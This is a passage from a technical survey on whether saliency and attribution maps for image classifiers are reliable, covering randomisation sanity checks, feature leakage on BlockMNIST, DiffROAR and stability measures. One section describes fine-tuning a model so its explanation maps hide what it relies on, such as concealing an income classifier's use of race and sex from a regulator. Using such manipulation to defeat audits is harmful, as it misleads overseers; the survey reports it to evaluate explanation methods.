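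In maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks had random weights, but the rank correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input (or by its difference from a baseline). Where a pixel is zero, the product is zero whatever the gradient is, so a digit on a black background keeps its outline even in an untrained network. People could easily mistake the outline for evidence about the model.

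Adebayo and colleagues also showed that a plain edge detector, which uses no model, produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps. An edge detector should be very stable under invisible changes to an image, because the edges hardly move. Its output would do well on stability while containing no information about the model, like the constant map used as a control in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*.

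A method that generated random noise from a seed computed from the weights would pass the test, so passing shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way. The test also doesn't measure fragility, since the input gradient passes even though its maps are easy to change with an invisible perturbation.

Later papers question whether even failing the test is conclusive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) treats the test as a causal experiment with confounding factors. On its custom tasks, Guided Backprop did as well as the ordinary gradient in a modified version of the test, so Guided Backprop's failure on ImageNet may be partly due to the task. Adebayo and colleagues also concede that the architecture alone gives networks with random weights useful representations, and that a map may reflect these.

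The randomisation test may also be easier to pass than it looks. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that leaves the backpropagated gradients unmodified was sensitive to randomisation. One explanation it offers is that random weights make the network's function less smooth, which adds noise to the gradients. If so, a map could change because of this noise, even if the original map did not show what the trained network had learned.

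Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, object that randomising the weights changes the function the method is supposed to explain. When the map and the prediction don't match, either the method or the changed function could be responsible. This objection is strong against treating a changed map as a success but weaker against treating an unchanged map as a failure. A map that is the same for a trained and an untrained network can hardly show what training added, unless both networks respond to the same parts of the image.

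The test is still routinely used despite these criticisms and another in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied it to networks that locate objects, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents it as a necessary condition for any explanation method. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran it on the maps of a new architecture, found that they changed, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The test doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because it can rule out some maps but can't confirm that the remaining ones are correct.

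### Changing the method's settings

Many attribution methods have settings that the user must choose. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) varied these settings while keeping the image and the model fixed. They used 1,735 ImageNet images that two standard networks and their robust versions all classified correctly.

LIME hides random groups of neighbouring pixels and scores each group by how high the class score stays when that group is visible. Rerunning it with a different random seed often gave a different map. Another method slides a square patch over the image and records how much the prediction changes at each position. For a tennis ball 84 pixels wide, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave blank maps. For a ball 19 pixels wide, large patches marked an area bigger than the ball.

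The seed result is stronger evidence against the methods than the patch-size result. Two LIME runs that differ only in the random seed estimate the same quantity, so any difference between them is error. Changing the patch size changes the quantity being measured. Hiding a 5-pixel square in a large ball barely affects the prediction, so a blank map is correct at that patch size and misleads only someone who wanted to know whether the model needs the ball at all. As in the $\max(x_1,x_2)$ example, removing a part and removing everything can correctly give different answers.

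Changing LIME's random seed can change the map of one image while leaving the average score for the dataset almost the same. Bansal and colleagues measured the accuracy of LIME's maps by revealing pixels in the order of their scores and recording how quickly the class probability rose. Averaged over all images, this measure varied about 130 times more when they changed the number of pixel groups than when they changed the seed. A doctor looking at one map would learn little from that average about whether a second run would produce a similar map.

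Even when the method's settings cause a map's accuracy to vary, the amount of variation depends partly on the network. Across the four settings Bansal and colleagues compared, map accuracy varied 2.4 times less on average for robust networks than for standard ones. The advantage wasn't consistent for LIME or for large changes in patch size. Their explanation is that robust training protects against changes to individual pixels but not against hiding whole regions.

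Sensitivity to settings doesn't explain why the input gradient is fragile, because the input gradient has no settings. Random sampling does affect how to measure fragility in the methods that use it. Two runs of LIME on the same unperturbed image differ, so only the change beyond that difference can count as an effect of the perturbation.

### Fine-tuning a model to change its maps

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, left the images alone and altered the model. They fine-tuned trained networks on ImageNet with an extra term in the loss:

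$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{map}}$$

Heo and colleagues manipulated models using a loss with two terms. One keeps the classifications accurate, and the other penalises maps that differ from what the manipulator wants. In one version, the maps had to highlight the picture's frame, whatever the picture showed. With VGG19 and Grad-CAM, this succeeded on 89.2% of 10,000 validation images, by a threshold they chose, and accuracy fell only from 72.4% to 71.5%. Another version swapped the maps for "African elephant" and "firetruck" in images containing both. It worked on about 95% of test images for VGG19 and on none for DenseNet121. Heo and colleagues warn that a developer could use the technique to hide an income classifier's reliance on race and sex from a regulator.

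Whether this is a failure of the method alone depends on whether the model's function stayed the same. Similar accuracy doesn't establish that, because two classifiers that are each right on 72% of images could, in principle, give different labels to more than half of the images. Fine-tuning did change the weights, and Heo and colleagues suggest that it finds a different decision boundary with nearly the same accuracy but very different gradients. If so, the new input gradient correctly describes the new model's local sensitivity.

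They have better evidence on reliance. For a DenseNet121 manipulated to alter its Grad-CAM maps, they disturbed pixels in the order given by the original map and measured how much the prediction degraded. The results were almost identical for the original and manipulated networks. Following the manipulated map instead degraded the prediction less than disturbing pixels at random. So the manipulated network still seems to rely on much the same regions as before, and its new map is wrong about them. This evidence comes from averages over 10,000 images for one network and one kind of manipulation, but it points to a failure of the method. The case therefore belongs in this section only if the map is supposed to show reliance rather than local sensitivity.

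Srinivas and Fleuret offer the softmax shift as an analytical explanation for Heo and colleagues' experimental results, and it may account for part of them. Recomputing the manipulated maps from probabilities would test this, since any change caused by a shift would disappear. Penalising differences from the original model's outputs keeps the function fixed more strictly than only checking accuracy. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) uses such a penalty to study whether fine-tuning can also manipulate pictures of what individual units detect and diagrams of the connections between them.

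Heo and colleagues also fooled Grad-CAM on an adversarially trained ResNet50, while the model's accuracy on clean and attacked images held steady. Robust predictions therefore didn't protect the map against someone who could change the weights. SmoothGrad was harder to fool, and doing so in a visually convincing way on VGG19 lowered top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct label is among the model's five best guesses) by about 10%.

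These experiments show that a network's classification accuracy only loosely constrains its gradients. Ordinary training constrains them just as loosely, which makes it more plausible that a standard network's gradients could change sharply between neighbouring images. But the experiments don't test that, because they compare two models on the same image.

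## Do gradients mark the features a model relies on?

Most people who look at a gradient map take the bright parts to be the parts of the image the model used. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the assumption behind this reading, that pixels with a larger input gradient, ignoring its sign, matter more for the prediction than pixels with a smaller one. Nobody knows which pixels a network uses in a photograph, so they built a dataset for which they did know.

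### A digit and a drawing that means nothing

MNIST is a standard dataset of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. A BlockMNIST image has two blocks of that size, stacked vertically in random order. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the image's class. The null block contains a square with lines drawn across it, whatever the class, so it gives no information about the class.

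Shah and colleagues used these images to train a ResNet18 (a smaller relative of ResNet-50) and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which every unit is connected to every unit in the next layer. The networks reached 99.99% accuracy on new images. To check that the networks didn't rely on the null block, Shah and colleagues set all its pixels to zero, and the predicted label stayed the same on almost every image.

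The input gradients of the standard networks still highlighted both the digit and the null block. A reader of these maps would conclude that the meaningless drawing in the null block had contributed to the decision. After adversarial training, the gradients of both architectures highlighted the digit but not the null block. The attribution method was the same, so the difference came from the networks. The pattern also appeared with other pairs of digits and with all ten digits as classes.

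This result probably doesn't arise because the gradients retain traces of the random weights from which training started. On the four benchmarks of ordinary images that Shah and colleagues used, the gradients were at least ten times larger after training than before, and the two sets of values were uncorrelated.

### Feature leakage

Their explanation, which they call feature leakage, is that the gradient for one image also highlights places where informative features appear in other images. Half of the BlockMNIST images have the digit at the top, so the network has to respond to the strokes of a digit there. It remains sensitive to that area when the digit is at the bottom, so the gradient highlights the top too.

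To test this, they made a version of the dataset in which the digit is always at the top. The gradients of standard networks trained on it highlighted the digit and suppressed the null block. The drawing in the null block hadn't changed, so its sharp edges alone can't explain why the gradients highlighted it before. These networks had learned to look for digits only at the top, and their accuracy fell to about 55%, barely better than guessing, on images with the digit at the bottom.

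Leakage also affects attribution methods other than the input gradient. On standard networks trained on BlockMNIST, the null block showed up in maps from integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, Guided Backprop, LRP and occlusion, which slides a patch over the image. With the digit fixed at the top, the null block disappeared from nearly all of these maps. The exception was LRP on ResNet18, which still highlighted the block, even when the network was adversarially trained. Leakage can't explain a highlighted block where no digit ever appeared, so the attribution method is probably at fault in that case.

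### Ten coordinates, five of them relevant

Shah and colleagues also proved that leakage occurs in a simplified version of the dataset. Each input $x$ has $d$ blocks of numbers, and its label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. One block $j$, chosen at random from the first half, carries the signal $y\,u^*$, where $u^*$ is a fixed pattern of length one. Every block also contains a little noise $\eta g_i$:

$$x=[\,\eta g_1,\;\dots,\;y\,u^*+\eta g_j,\;\dots,\;\eta g_d\,]$$

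The blocks in the second half never carry a signal. The theorem concerns ReLU networks with a single, infinitely wide hidden layer. Earlier work by Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach had shown that if training such a network converges, the result is a max-margin classifier, which is one whose lowest score for the correct label, over the whole dataset, is as high as its limited weights allow. Shah and colleagues prove that if $\eta<1/(10d)$, there is a max-margin classifier whose loss gradient for every input satisfies

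$$\big\|\nabla_{x_i}\mathcal{L}(x,y)\big\|=\begin{cases}c>0 & \text{for every block } i\le d/2\\ 0 & \text{for every block } i>d/2\end{cases}$$

The gradient correctly excludes the blocks that never matter, but it doesn't distinguish the block carrying the signal from the others that can matter.

The smallest case has ten blocks of one number each, no noise, and $u^*=1$. One of the first five coordinates is $+1$ or $-1$, and the other nine are zero. Apart from a constant factor, the classifier in the proof is then

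$$S(x)=\tfrac12\big[\text{ReLU}(1+s)-\text{ReLU}(1-s)\big],\qquad s=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5$$

which equals $s$ whenever $s$ is between $-1$ and $1$. Adding up the five coordinates is an economical solution, because the same two hidden units serve all five positions. Suppose that the signal is in the third coordinate and $y=+1$, so that $x_3=1$ and the score is 1.

| Coordinate | Value | Input gradient | Fall in score when set to zero |
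|---|---|---|---|
| $x_3$ (signal) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_1,x_2,x_4,x_5$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $x_6$ to $x_{10}$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(This input lies on a kink, and the gradient is the one just below it. Just above, it is ½ for all five relevant coordinates.)

The gradient column is accurate, since lowering $x_1$ from 0 to −0.1 lowers the score by 0.1, exactly as lowering $x_3$ from 1 to 0.9 does. But it is a wrong guide to reliance, because this input's label depends entirely on $x_3$. The gradient shows where a signal would affect the score if present, which Shah and colleagues concede seems natural in hindsight. Reliance here also depends on the value that replaces a feature. If $x_1$ became −1, the value that marks the other class, the score would fall by 1. Zero is the right replacement only because it means "no signal here" in this dataset.

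Multiplying each gradient by its input would remove the leak in this example, because the coordinates without a signal are exactly zero. This doesn't work for BlockMNIST, where the null block contains a drawing.

The misleading map is also perfectly stable, because $S$ depends on a single weighted sum, as does the simplest curved model that Ghorbani and colleagues analysed. Fragility is therefore a separate problem from leakage, and a method that only made maps more stable would not fix this error.

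The theorem shows that such a classifier exists, but not that training always finds it. Shah and colleagues trained ordinary MLPs with 10,000 hidden units on the ten-coordinate data. The standard ones put equal gradient on all five relevant coordinates, as the theorem predicts. When the same architecture was trained adversarially, with each coordinate allowed to change by 0.35, its gradients highlighted only the signal. Both kinds reached 100% accuracy. Changes of that size can move $s$ by 1.75, enough to flip the label, so adversarial training has to find a classifier that doesn't simply add up the coordinates. Shah and colleagues couldn't derive this classifier, but they conjecture its form and prove that, if the conjecture is correct, the gradient is nonzero only at the signal.

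### The label and the score

Shah and colleagues conclude from the zeroing test that the networks' predictions on BlockMNIST depend only on the digit. The test shows this for the label, but the score can change a lot without changing the label, especially in a network that is almost never wrong. Their occlusion maps, which measure a form of reliance, also highlighted the null block, and this suggests that the score does change. Some of the brightness in the gradient map may therefore reflect a real dependence of the score on the drawing, though one too weak to affect the label.

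In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) define leakage as a classifier's reliance on uninformative parts of the input, and try to reduce it by repairing the classifier. They trained a new network on BlockMNIST, and its integrated gradients again spread into the null block. They then edited the weights of selected layers so that an image with the null block produced the same internal activations as a clean version of it. Editing with a single clean image lowered their leakage score from 3.597 to 2.417, while accuracy fell only from 99.17% to 99.03%.

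The repair confirms that changing the network can reduce leakage while the attribution method stays the same. It doesn't settle whether the original network relied on the drawing, because the comparison reports accuracy and leakage but not the share of labels that stay the same when the null block is blank. On that test, Shah and colleagues' networks hardly relied on the drawing.

### Photographs and DiffROAR

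For ordinary images, where the correct attribution is not known, Shah and colleagues built on remove-and-retrain (ROAR), a test that Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019. ROAR deletes the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures how far accuracy falls. Retraining is needed because a network that has never seen images with missing pixels may fail on them for that reason alone. By this test, many popular attribution methods were no better than a random ranking.

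DiffROAR compares the two ends of the ranking. For each image, one copy keeps the $k$% of pixels with the largest gradients and another keeps the $k$% with the smallest, and all other pixels become zero. The predictive power of a set of copies is the best accuracy that a network of architecture $M$ can reach when trained and tested on them. For an attribution method $\mathcal{A}$, the measure is

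$$\text{DiffROAR}_M(\mathcal{A},k)=\text{PredPower}_M(\mathcal{A}_k^{\text{top}})-\text{PredPower}_M(\mathcal{A}_k^{\text{bot}})$$

A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative value means a new network learns more from the pixels with the smallest gradients than from those with the largest, the opposite of what the assumption implies. Shah and colleagues averaged five runs per setting on four datasets: SVHN (photographed house numbers), Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10, and ImageNet-10, which sorts 80,000 ImageNet photographs into ten broad classes.

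| Dataset and network | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, MLP | Positive at every $k$ below 100% | Positive, and 10 to 30 points higher at $k=10\%$ |
| Fashion MNIST, MLP | No better than random at most $k$ | Positive |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | Negative for $k$ below 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10, ResNet18 | Negative for $k$ below 40% | Positive |

A larger perturbation budget in adversarial training raised the score on all four datasets. Replacing pixels with random noise instead of zeros made no difference on CIFAR-10, and neither did changing the learning rate or other training settings.

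The negative values don't appear in every standard network. At $k=20\%$, Shah and colleagues report about −5 points for DenseNet121, +2 for InceptionV3 and +1 for VGG11, compared with about 15 for adversarially trained versions of all three. The SVHN result is clearly positive. The gap between standard and robust models remains, but how badly a standard model's gradients rank pixels depends on the network and the data.

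### The objection to retraining

DiffROAR uses a network's gradients to choose pixels, then trains new networks on those pixels. The new networks' accuracy measures how much information about the label the pixels contain. DiffROAR never tests the original network, which may have used only some of that information.

Suppose two pixels always have the same value, either is enough to determine the label, and a network uses only the first. Its gradient is large for the first pixel and zero for the second, which exactly matches what the network relies on. But a new network can learn the task equally well from either pixel, so DiffROAR is zero, the score of a random ranking. A new network could also learn something about the class from the pattern of blanked pixels.

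Shah and colleagues acknowledge that DiffROAR isn't conclusive because it assumes the new networks learn the same features as the original. They cite evidence that networks of the same architecture tend to learn similar features. Without retraining, standard ResNets still failed, but standard MLPs passed.

Yang and colleagues object to both retraining a network and randomising its weights because each changes the function being explained. For their benchmark, they instead plant a backdoor, a trigger pattern that controls the network's prediction, so they know in advance which pixels the map should highlight and can test the same network they explain.

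Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, examined why ROAR gives such poor results. They point out that an attribution reflects what the model has learned, whereas retraining fits whatever information is left in the data. Besides duplicate features, they identify a problem with the sign of the scores. ROAR removes pixels from the highest score down, so pixels with large negative scores, which count against the predicted class, remain in the image. The new network learns from these pixels, which can be very informative. In one example, they removed 90% of the pixels by the absolute size of their integrated gradients, which also removed those with large negative scores. Retrained accuracy was then 6% lower than when pixels were removed at random.

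This explains some of ROAR's results but not the main results of Shah and colleagues, because they had already ranked pixels by absolute size. The problem of duplicate features still applies to their results.

Cai and colleagues then designed two tests that stay closer to the original network. One keeps the highest-ranked pixels, and the other removes the pixels with the largest scores of either sign. Both retrain only the network's last layer, so most of what the network has learned stays fixed, but the frozen layers must process damaged images they weren't trained on. The tests compared the input gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL10 (a set of somewhat larger photographs). Only integrated gradients clearly beat a random ranking in both tests on all three datasets. Plain gradients of standard networks therefore rank pixels unreliably even in tests designed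 to be fairer to attribution methods.

On a transformer trained on ImageNet, integrated gradients produced a ranking almost indistinguishable from random. Cai and colleagues suggest two causes: long flat stretches on the path from the baseline and features whose effects cancel. For $f(x_1,x_2)=(x_1-x_2)^2$ at the point $(1,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, the score is zero all along the path, so both attributions are zero, yet setting either feature alone to zero raises the score from 0 to 1.

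BlockMNIST avoids the retraining objection because its designers knew which block determined the class and tested reliance by blanking the other block and running the original network on the result. The half-black images were unlike anything in the training data, but that would be a reason to distrust a changed label, not an unchanged one. BlockMNIST can't show how much leakage occurs in a network trained on photographs, where objects aren't in one of two fixed places.

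### Watermarks

A controlled experiment on photographs found another way that a bright region in a saliency map can mislead. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs using three versions of the training pictures. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark helped to identify the class. In the second, half of each class had it, and in the third, no training picture did.

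The first group of networks used the watermark as a clue. Their score for ranking dogs above cats (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) was 0.92 on similar pictures and fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. The networks trained with an even split scored about 0.89 on all three kinds of test picture. Clark and colleagues then computed maps with five methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of LRP, but not the plain input gradient. In all three groups, the maps gave pixels under a watermark about twice the importance of the average pixel. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that importance. Between the first two groups, whether it had been a useful clue in training explained 2% or 3%.

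Feature leakage can't explain this, because the watermark received the most importance in networks trained without watermarks. Clark and colleagues attribute it to salience, meaning brightness and sharp edges in the test picture. When they reversed the colour encoding so that dark pixels had the high values, Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark, although the networks classified about as well as before. Kindermans and colleagues found a similar failure when they shifted the encoding of the inputs.

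But a saliency map can be correct to highlight a watermark that is unrelated to the class. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) discusses suppressor variables, which influence a model's prediction although they don't depend on the correct answer. A watermark lying over a dog's ear changes the ear's pixels, and a good classifier may use the rest of the watermark to correct for it. The networks trained with an even split may have relied on the watermark in this way, in which case a map that highlighted it would be correct. In BlockMNIST the null block doesn't overlap the digit, so the model has nothing to correct for. The results for the first two groups are harder to excuse, because all five methods gave them nearly the same maps even though one group treated the watermark as evidence for "dog" and did much worse when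 that stopped being true, and the other did not.

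## Does the model's computation change when the map does?

A stable map can mislead, as the BlockMNIST experiments showed, and a map that changes can still give the correct slope at each image. This leaves open whether anything else in the model changes when its map does. Ghorbani and colleagues attribute fragile maps to a fragile network, but a network can be fragile, or non-robust, in two senses.

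### Flipping the label and turning the gradient

In the usual sense, a network is non-robust if a tiny perturbation changes its predicted label. In the other sense, the label holds but the input gradient changes sharply. Write $m(x)$ for the lead of the predicted class's logit over the runner-up's. The smallest change per pixel that flips the label, and the change in the gradient under a perturbation $\delta$, are roughly

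$$\varepsilon_{\text{flip}}\approx\frac{m(x)}{\|\nabla m(x)\|_1},\qquad \|\nabla f(x+\delta)-\nabla f(x)\|\approx\|H(x)\,\delta\|$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute slopes of all the pixels. The label is easy to flip if the lead is small compared with its slope. The gradient is easy to turn if the slope itself changes quickly, and the first formula has no term for that.

Neither a fragile label nor a fragile gradient implies the other. Suppose a linear model on CIFAR-10 images has a lead of 1 and a slope of 0.1 for each of the 3,072 inputs. A change of about 0.003 per input, less than one step between the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file, flips its label, but its gradient never changes. No perturbation can flip the label of the $\max(x_1,x_2)$ model, but a tiny one can switch its gradient from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$. For the simplest curved model, $f(x)=g(w^\top x)$, Bhusal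 and colleagues prove that the gradient changes by at most $\sup|g''|\,\|w\|^2\,\|\delta\|$. The corresponding bound on the change in the score contains $g'$ instead of $g''$, so a score can have a gentle slope that still changes direction often.

A network's unstable predictions make the fragility of its saliency maps harder to measure. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) added random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel to copies of one image, and their network misclassified about half of the copies. At 0.06 it misclassified 85%. A test of the map has to discard the copies whose predicted label changed, so it covers only part of the image's neighbourhood.

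### The direction that changes the map most

Ghorbani and colleagues measured whether the two weaknesses share a direction. For each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, they compared the direction that changes the score fastest (the gradient of the score) with the direction that changes the gradient fastest (the first right singular vector of the Hessian). For this experiment, they replaced ReLU with softplus and retrained the network, because the Hessian of a ReLU network is zero almost everywhere. Accuracy was 73% with either function. The two directions were "generally orthogonal".

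Their appendix gives a reason for this in a two-layer network, $S=\sum_j v_j\,g(w_j^\top x)$, whose weight vectors $w_j$ are at right angles to one another. The gradient is a weighted sum of all the weight vectors, but it changes fastest when the input moves along just one of them, that of the unit with the largest $|v_j\,g''(w_j^\top x)|\,\|w_j\|^2$. If 100 units contribute equally to the gradient, the angle between the gradient and any one of their weight vectors is about 84 degrees.

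The measurement shows that an attack could change the map with little effect on the score, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Two random directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions are nearly always within a few degrees of perpendicular, so we would expect this result even if the two directions were unrelated. The angle also doesn't show how far the gradient moves, and the score still changes slightly along the perpendicular direction. If the curvature there is 10, a step of length 0.1 changes the gradient by 1 and the score by about 0.05. Both directions come from derivatives of the output, so the angle doesn't show what happens in the hidden layers.

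### Dividing by the model's own change

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, argue that an explanation should vary wherever the model's behaviour does. They illustrate this with a small network trained on a two-class problem in the plane. All the perturbed copies of a point kept its label, but some produced hidden-layer activity that was far from the original's and resembled that of the other class. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's 2018 formula would count any change in these copies' explanations as instability.

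Agarwal and colleagues replaced it with three measures that share a numerator, the relative change in the explanation $\phi$. With $r(x)$ for the activations of a hidden layer and $z(x)$ for the logits, relative input stability (RIS), relative representation stability (RRS) and relative output stability (ROS) are

$$\text{RIS}=\max_{x'}\frac{\left\|\frac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|}{\max\!\left(\left\|\frac{x-x'}{x}\right\|,\,c\right)},\qquad \text{RRS}=\max_{x'}\frac{\left\|\frac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|}{\max\!\left(\left\|\frac{r(x)-r(x')}{r(x)}\right\|,\,c\right)},\qquad \text{ROS}=\max_{x'}\frac{\left\|\frac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|}{\max\!\left(\|z(x)-z(x')\|,\,c\right)}$$

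The division inside the norms is entry by entry, $x'$ ranges over nearby inputs with the same predicted label, and $c$ is a small floor that prevents division by zero. Higher values mean less stable explanations.

The experiment covered seven methods, including one that assigned importance at random, on tabular credit, bail and income data. It used 100 test points from each dataset and perturbed each point 50 times. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad did best on RRS and ROS, the measures that use the model's own change, by 12.7% on average. Every method had a lower typical value for RIS than for RRS or ROS, but this doesn't mean that maps are steadier relative to the input, because the three denominators are on different scales. The experiment had no independent record of when the models' behaviour changed, so it can't show which measure tracks such changes best.

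The $\max(x_1,x_2)$ model illustrates the difficulty. Written as $x_2+\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, it has one hidden unit, whose value is 0.01 at point A and 0 at point B. The score stays at 6.00, so ROS counts the whole flip of the gradient map against the explanation. RRS measured on the hidden unit alone would attribute most of the flip to the model, because the unit loses 100% of its value. But the full activation vector also includes $x_2$, which passes straight through. With $x_2$ first, the vector goes from $(0.99,\,0.01)$ at A to $(1.00,\,0)$ at B. (The network adds the constant 5 only at the output.) That change has length about 0.014, or about 1.4% of the vector's length of 0.99. The flip would therefore look about 70 times worse under RRS measured on the full vector than on the hidden unit alone.

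The same function can also be written as $x_1+\text{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$. The hidden unit then goes from 0 to 0.01, and its relative change is infinite. The two networks give the same output for every input and the same gradient wherever the features differ. But RRS is based on hidden units, so it depends on how a network implements its function as well as on the function itself.

In their experiments with neural networks, Agarwal and colleagues took $r(x)$ from the first hidden layer before the ReLU. These activations are a linear function of the input, so the size of a change in them doesn't show whether a unit has switched on or off. In the $\max$ model, the value before the ReLU is $x_1-x_2$. A fall of 0.02 in this value leaves the gradient unchanged if it starts at 0.03, but flips the gradient if it starts at 0.01. This works against RRS's purpose of detecting when a model reaches the same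 label by activating different neurons.

Kiourti and colleagues instead compare maps only between nearby inputs whose logits for the predicted class differ by at most $\delta$, so that they can judge the attribution method without penalising it for the model's weaknesses. To find such inputs, they train a generative adversarial network for each image, in which one network produces variations and another is trained to tell them from the original. Their score is the average distance between the maps. They tested it on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays, each with one well-trained network and one that had trained for only an epoch or two. An older measure, which compares an image's map with those of nearby training images, ranked integrated gradients last for the good CIFAR-10 network and fourth for the bad one. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order for both networks.

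If a ranking of methods stays the same when the network changes, that is some evidence that the differences between methods come from the methods. It doesn't show that the model's computation stays the same when a map changes. Points A and B have equal logits, so under this measure, as under ROS, the flip would count entirely against the gradient. The condition on the logits is also loose. In Kiourti and colleagues' examples, $\delta$ is 5, and lowering one logit by 5 divides the odds of that class against any other by about 148 if the other logits don't change.

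They also found that SmoothGrad was the second most stable method by their measure but had the lowest fidelity. Fidelity is the correlation between the attributions of a set of pixels and the fall in the logit when those pixels are replaced. SmoothGrad's stability, here and in the experiments of Agarwal and colleagues, therefore doesn't make it a good guide to what the model relies on.

Other work still measures only the map. Sengupta and colleagues (2026) proposed the reliability index $1/(1+\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the average distance between an explanation and its slightly perturbed versions. The index has no term for how much the model changed. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) reviews the three relative measures and quotes a definition that requires stability only under small changes to unimportant features. That definition is hard to apply because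 people usually compute a map to find out which features are unimportant.

If a network's logits barely change, even a modest change in the map can produce a bad ROS score. This matters for the adversarially trained networks that Bhusal and colleagues tested.

### When the comparison exaggerates the change

All of these measures assume that the numerator correctly measures how different the two maps are. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023) question this assumption in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*. Top-$k$ overlap counts a pixel as lost if the highest scores move one pixel to the left, just as if they had moved across the image. Distances between whole maps have the same problem if they compare the maps pixel by pixel.

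Their alternative, called LENS (locality-sensitive), accepts near misses. Let $S$ be the set of $k$ highest-scoring pixels before the perturbation and $T$ the set after it, and let $N_w(S)$ contain every pixel within $w$ rows and $w$ columns of a pixel in $S$. Then

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|S\cap T|}{k},\qquad w\text{-LENS-recall}=\frac{|N_w(S)\cap T|}{k}$$

The second quantity is the share of new top pixels that lie close to an old one. Kamath and colleagues noticed that top pixels tend to cluster in one part of an object, which makes them easier to displace. Their "diverse" version repeatedly picks the highest-scoring remaining pixel and excludes its neighbours, until it has $k$ pixels.

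In one photograph of a flower, an attack in the style of 2019 left an overlap of 0.14 between the integrated-gradients maps. With a tolerance of two pixels, recall was 0.40, and with diverse pixels as well it was 0.95. The averages for a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with random noise instead of an attack, show the same pattern:

| Attribution method | Overlap | Recall within 3 pixels | Recall within 3 pixels, diverse |
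|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| LRP | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Much of this increase is geometric, because a tolerance of three pixels turns each top pixel into a block of 49. If 1,000 top pixels were scattered at random over a 224 by 224 image, their blocks would cover about 62% of it, so two unrelated maps would have a recall of about 0.62, compared with an overlap of 0.02. Diverse pixels overlap less, so they would cover even more. The input gradient's recall of 0.79 is above chance, but by much less than the increase from 0.38 suggests. Real top pixels are clustered, which can push recall below the chance level, as it did for LRP (0.25). Most of LRP's new top pixels were more than three pixels from any old one, and the comparison didn't exaggerate that change.

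Kamath and colleagues also showed people flower photographs, each with its original map and a map from a perturbed copy. They report that 70% of answers agreed with the tolerant measure and 30% with top-$k$ overlap. They counted an answer as agreeing with overlap only if the person preferred the original map, so someone who found both maps relevant but clearly different counted as agreeing with the tolerant measure. The survey therefore doesn't show that people see the maps as the same.

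They then changed the attack to target the tolerant measure directly, but the new attack did worse than the original. This may mean that large shifts are harder to cause than small ones, though one failed attack is weak evidence of that. They suggest that a successful attack may need fundamentally different ideas.

Their criticism is strongest when the question is about a region. A doctor choosing a biopsy site doesn't care if the brightest pixel moves by one place. In the $\max$ example, if $x_1$ and $x_2$ were neighbouring pixels in a photograph, the gradient flip would move the bright spot by one pixel, and a map blurred by that much would hardly change. No reasonable tolerance would hide the flip if the pixels were in opposite corners.

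### Outcomes that would separate the readings

A changed map may mean that the model now uses different parts of the image, that only its slope has turned, or that the comparison makes a small shift look large. These possibilities lead to different predictions about the two images:

| What happened | Effect of blanking the newly bright region | Maps compared by area |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses different parts of the image | Lowers the score more in the second image | Differ |
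| Only the slope turned | Lowers the score about equally in both | Differ |
| The comparison exaggerates a small shift | Lowers the score about equally in both | Agree far more than unrelated maps |

Blanking the same region in both images helps separate the first two cases, which the input gradient can't do because it differs in both. Retraining the model separates them less well, because adversarial training could make the map more stable either by making the network rely on the same evidence across nearby inputs or merely by making its gradient smoother.

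Even the blanking test would miss a change in how the model processes the same pixels, as when a decision tree sends two similar inputs down different branches. One could detect this by running the network on the second image while fixing the hidden units that switched to their values from the first. If the score barely changes, the switch had little effect on the result. In the $\max$ model, holding the hidden unit at 0.01 at point B raises the score from 6.00 to 6.01.

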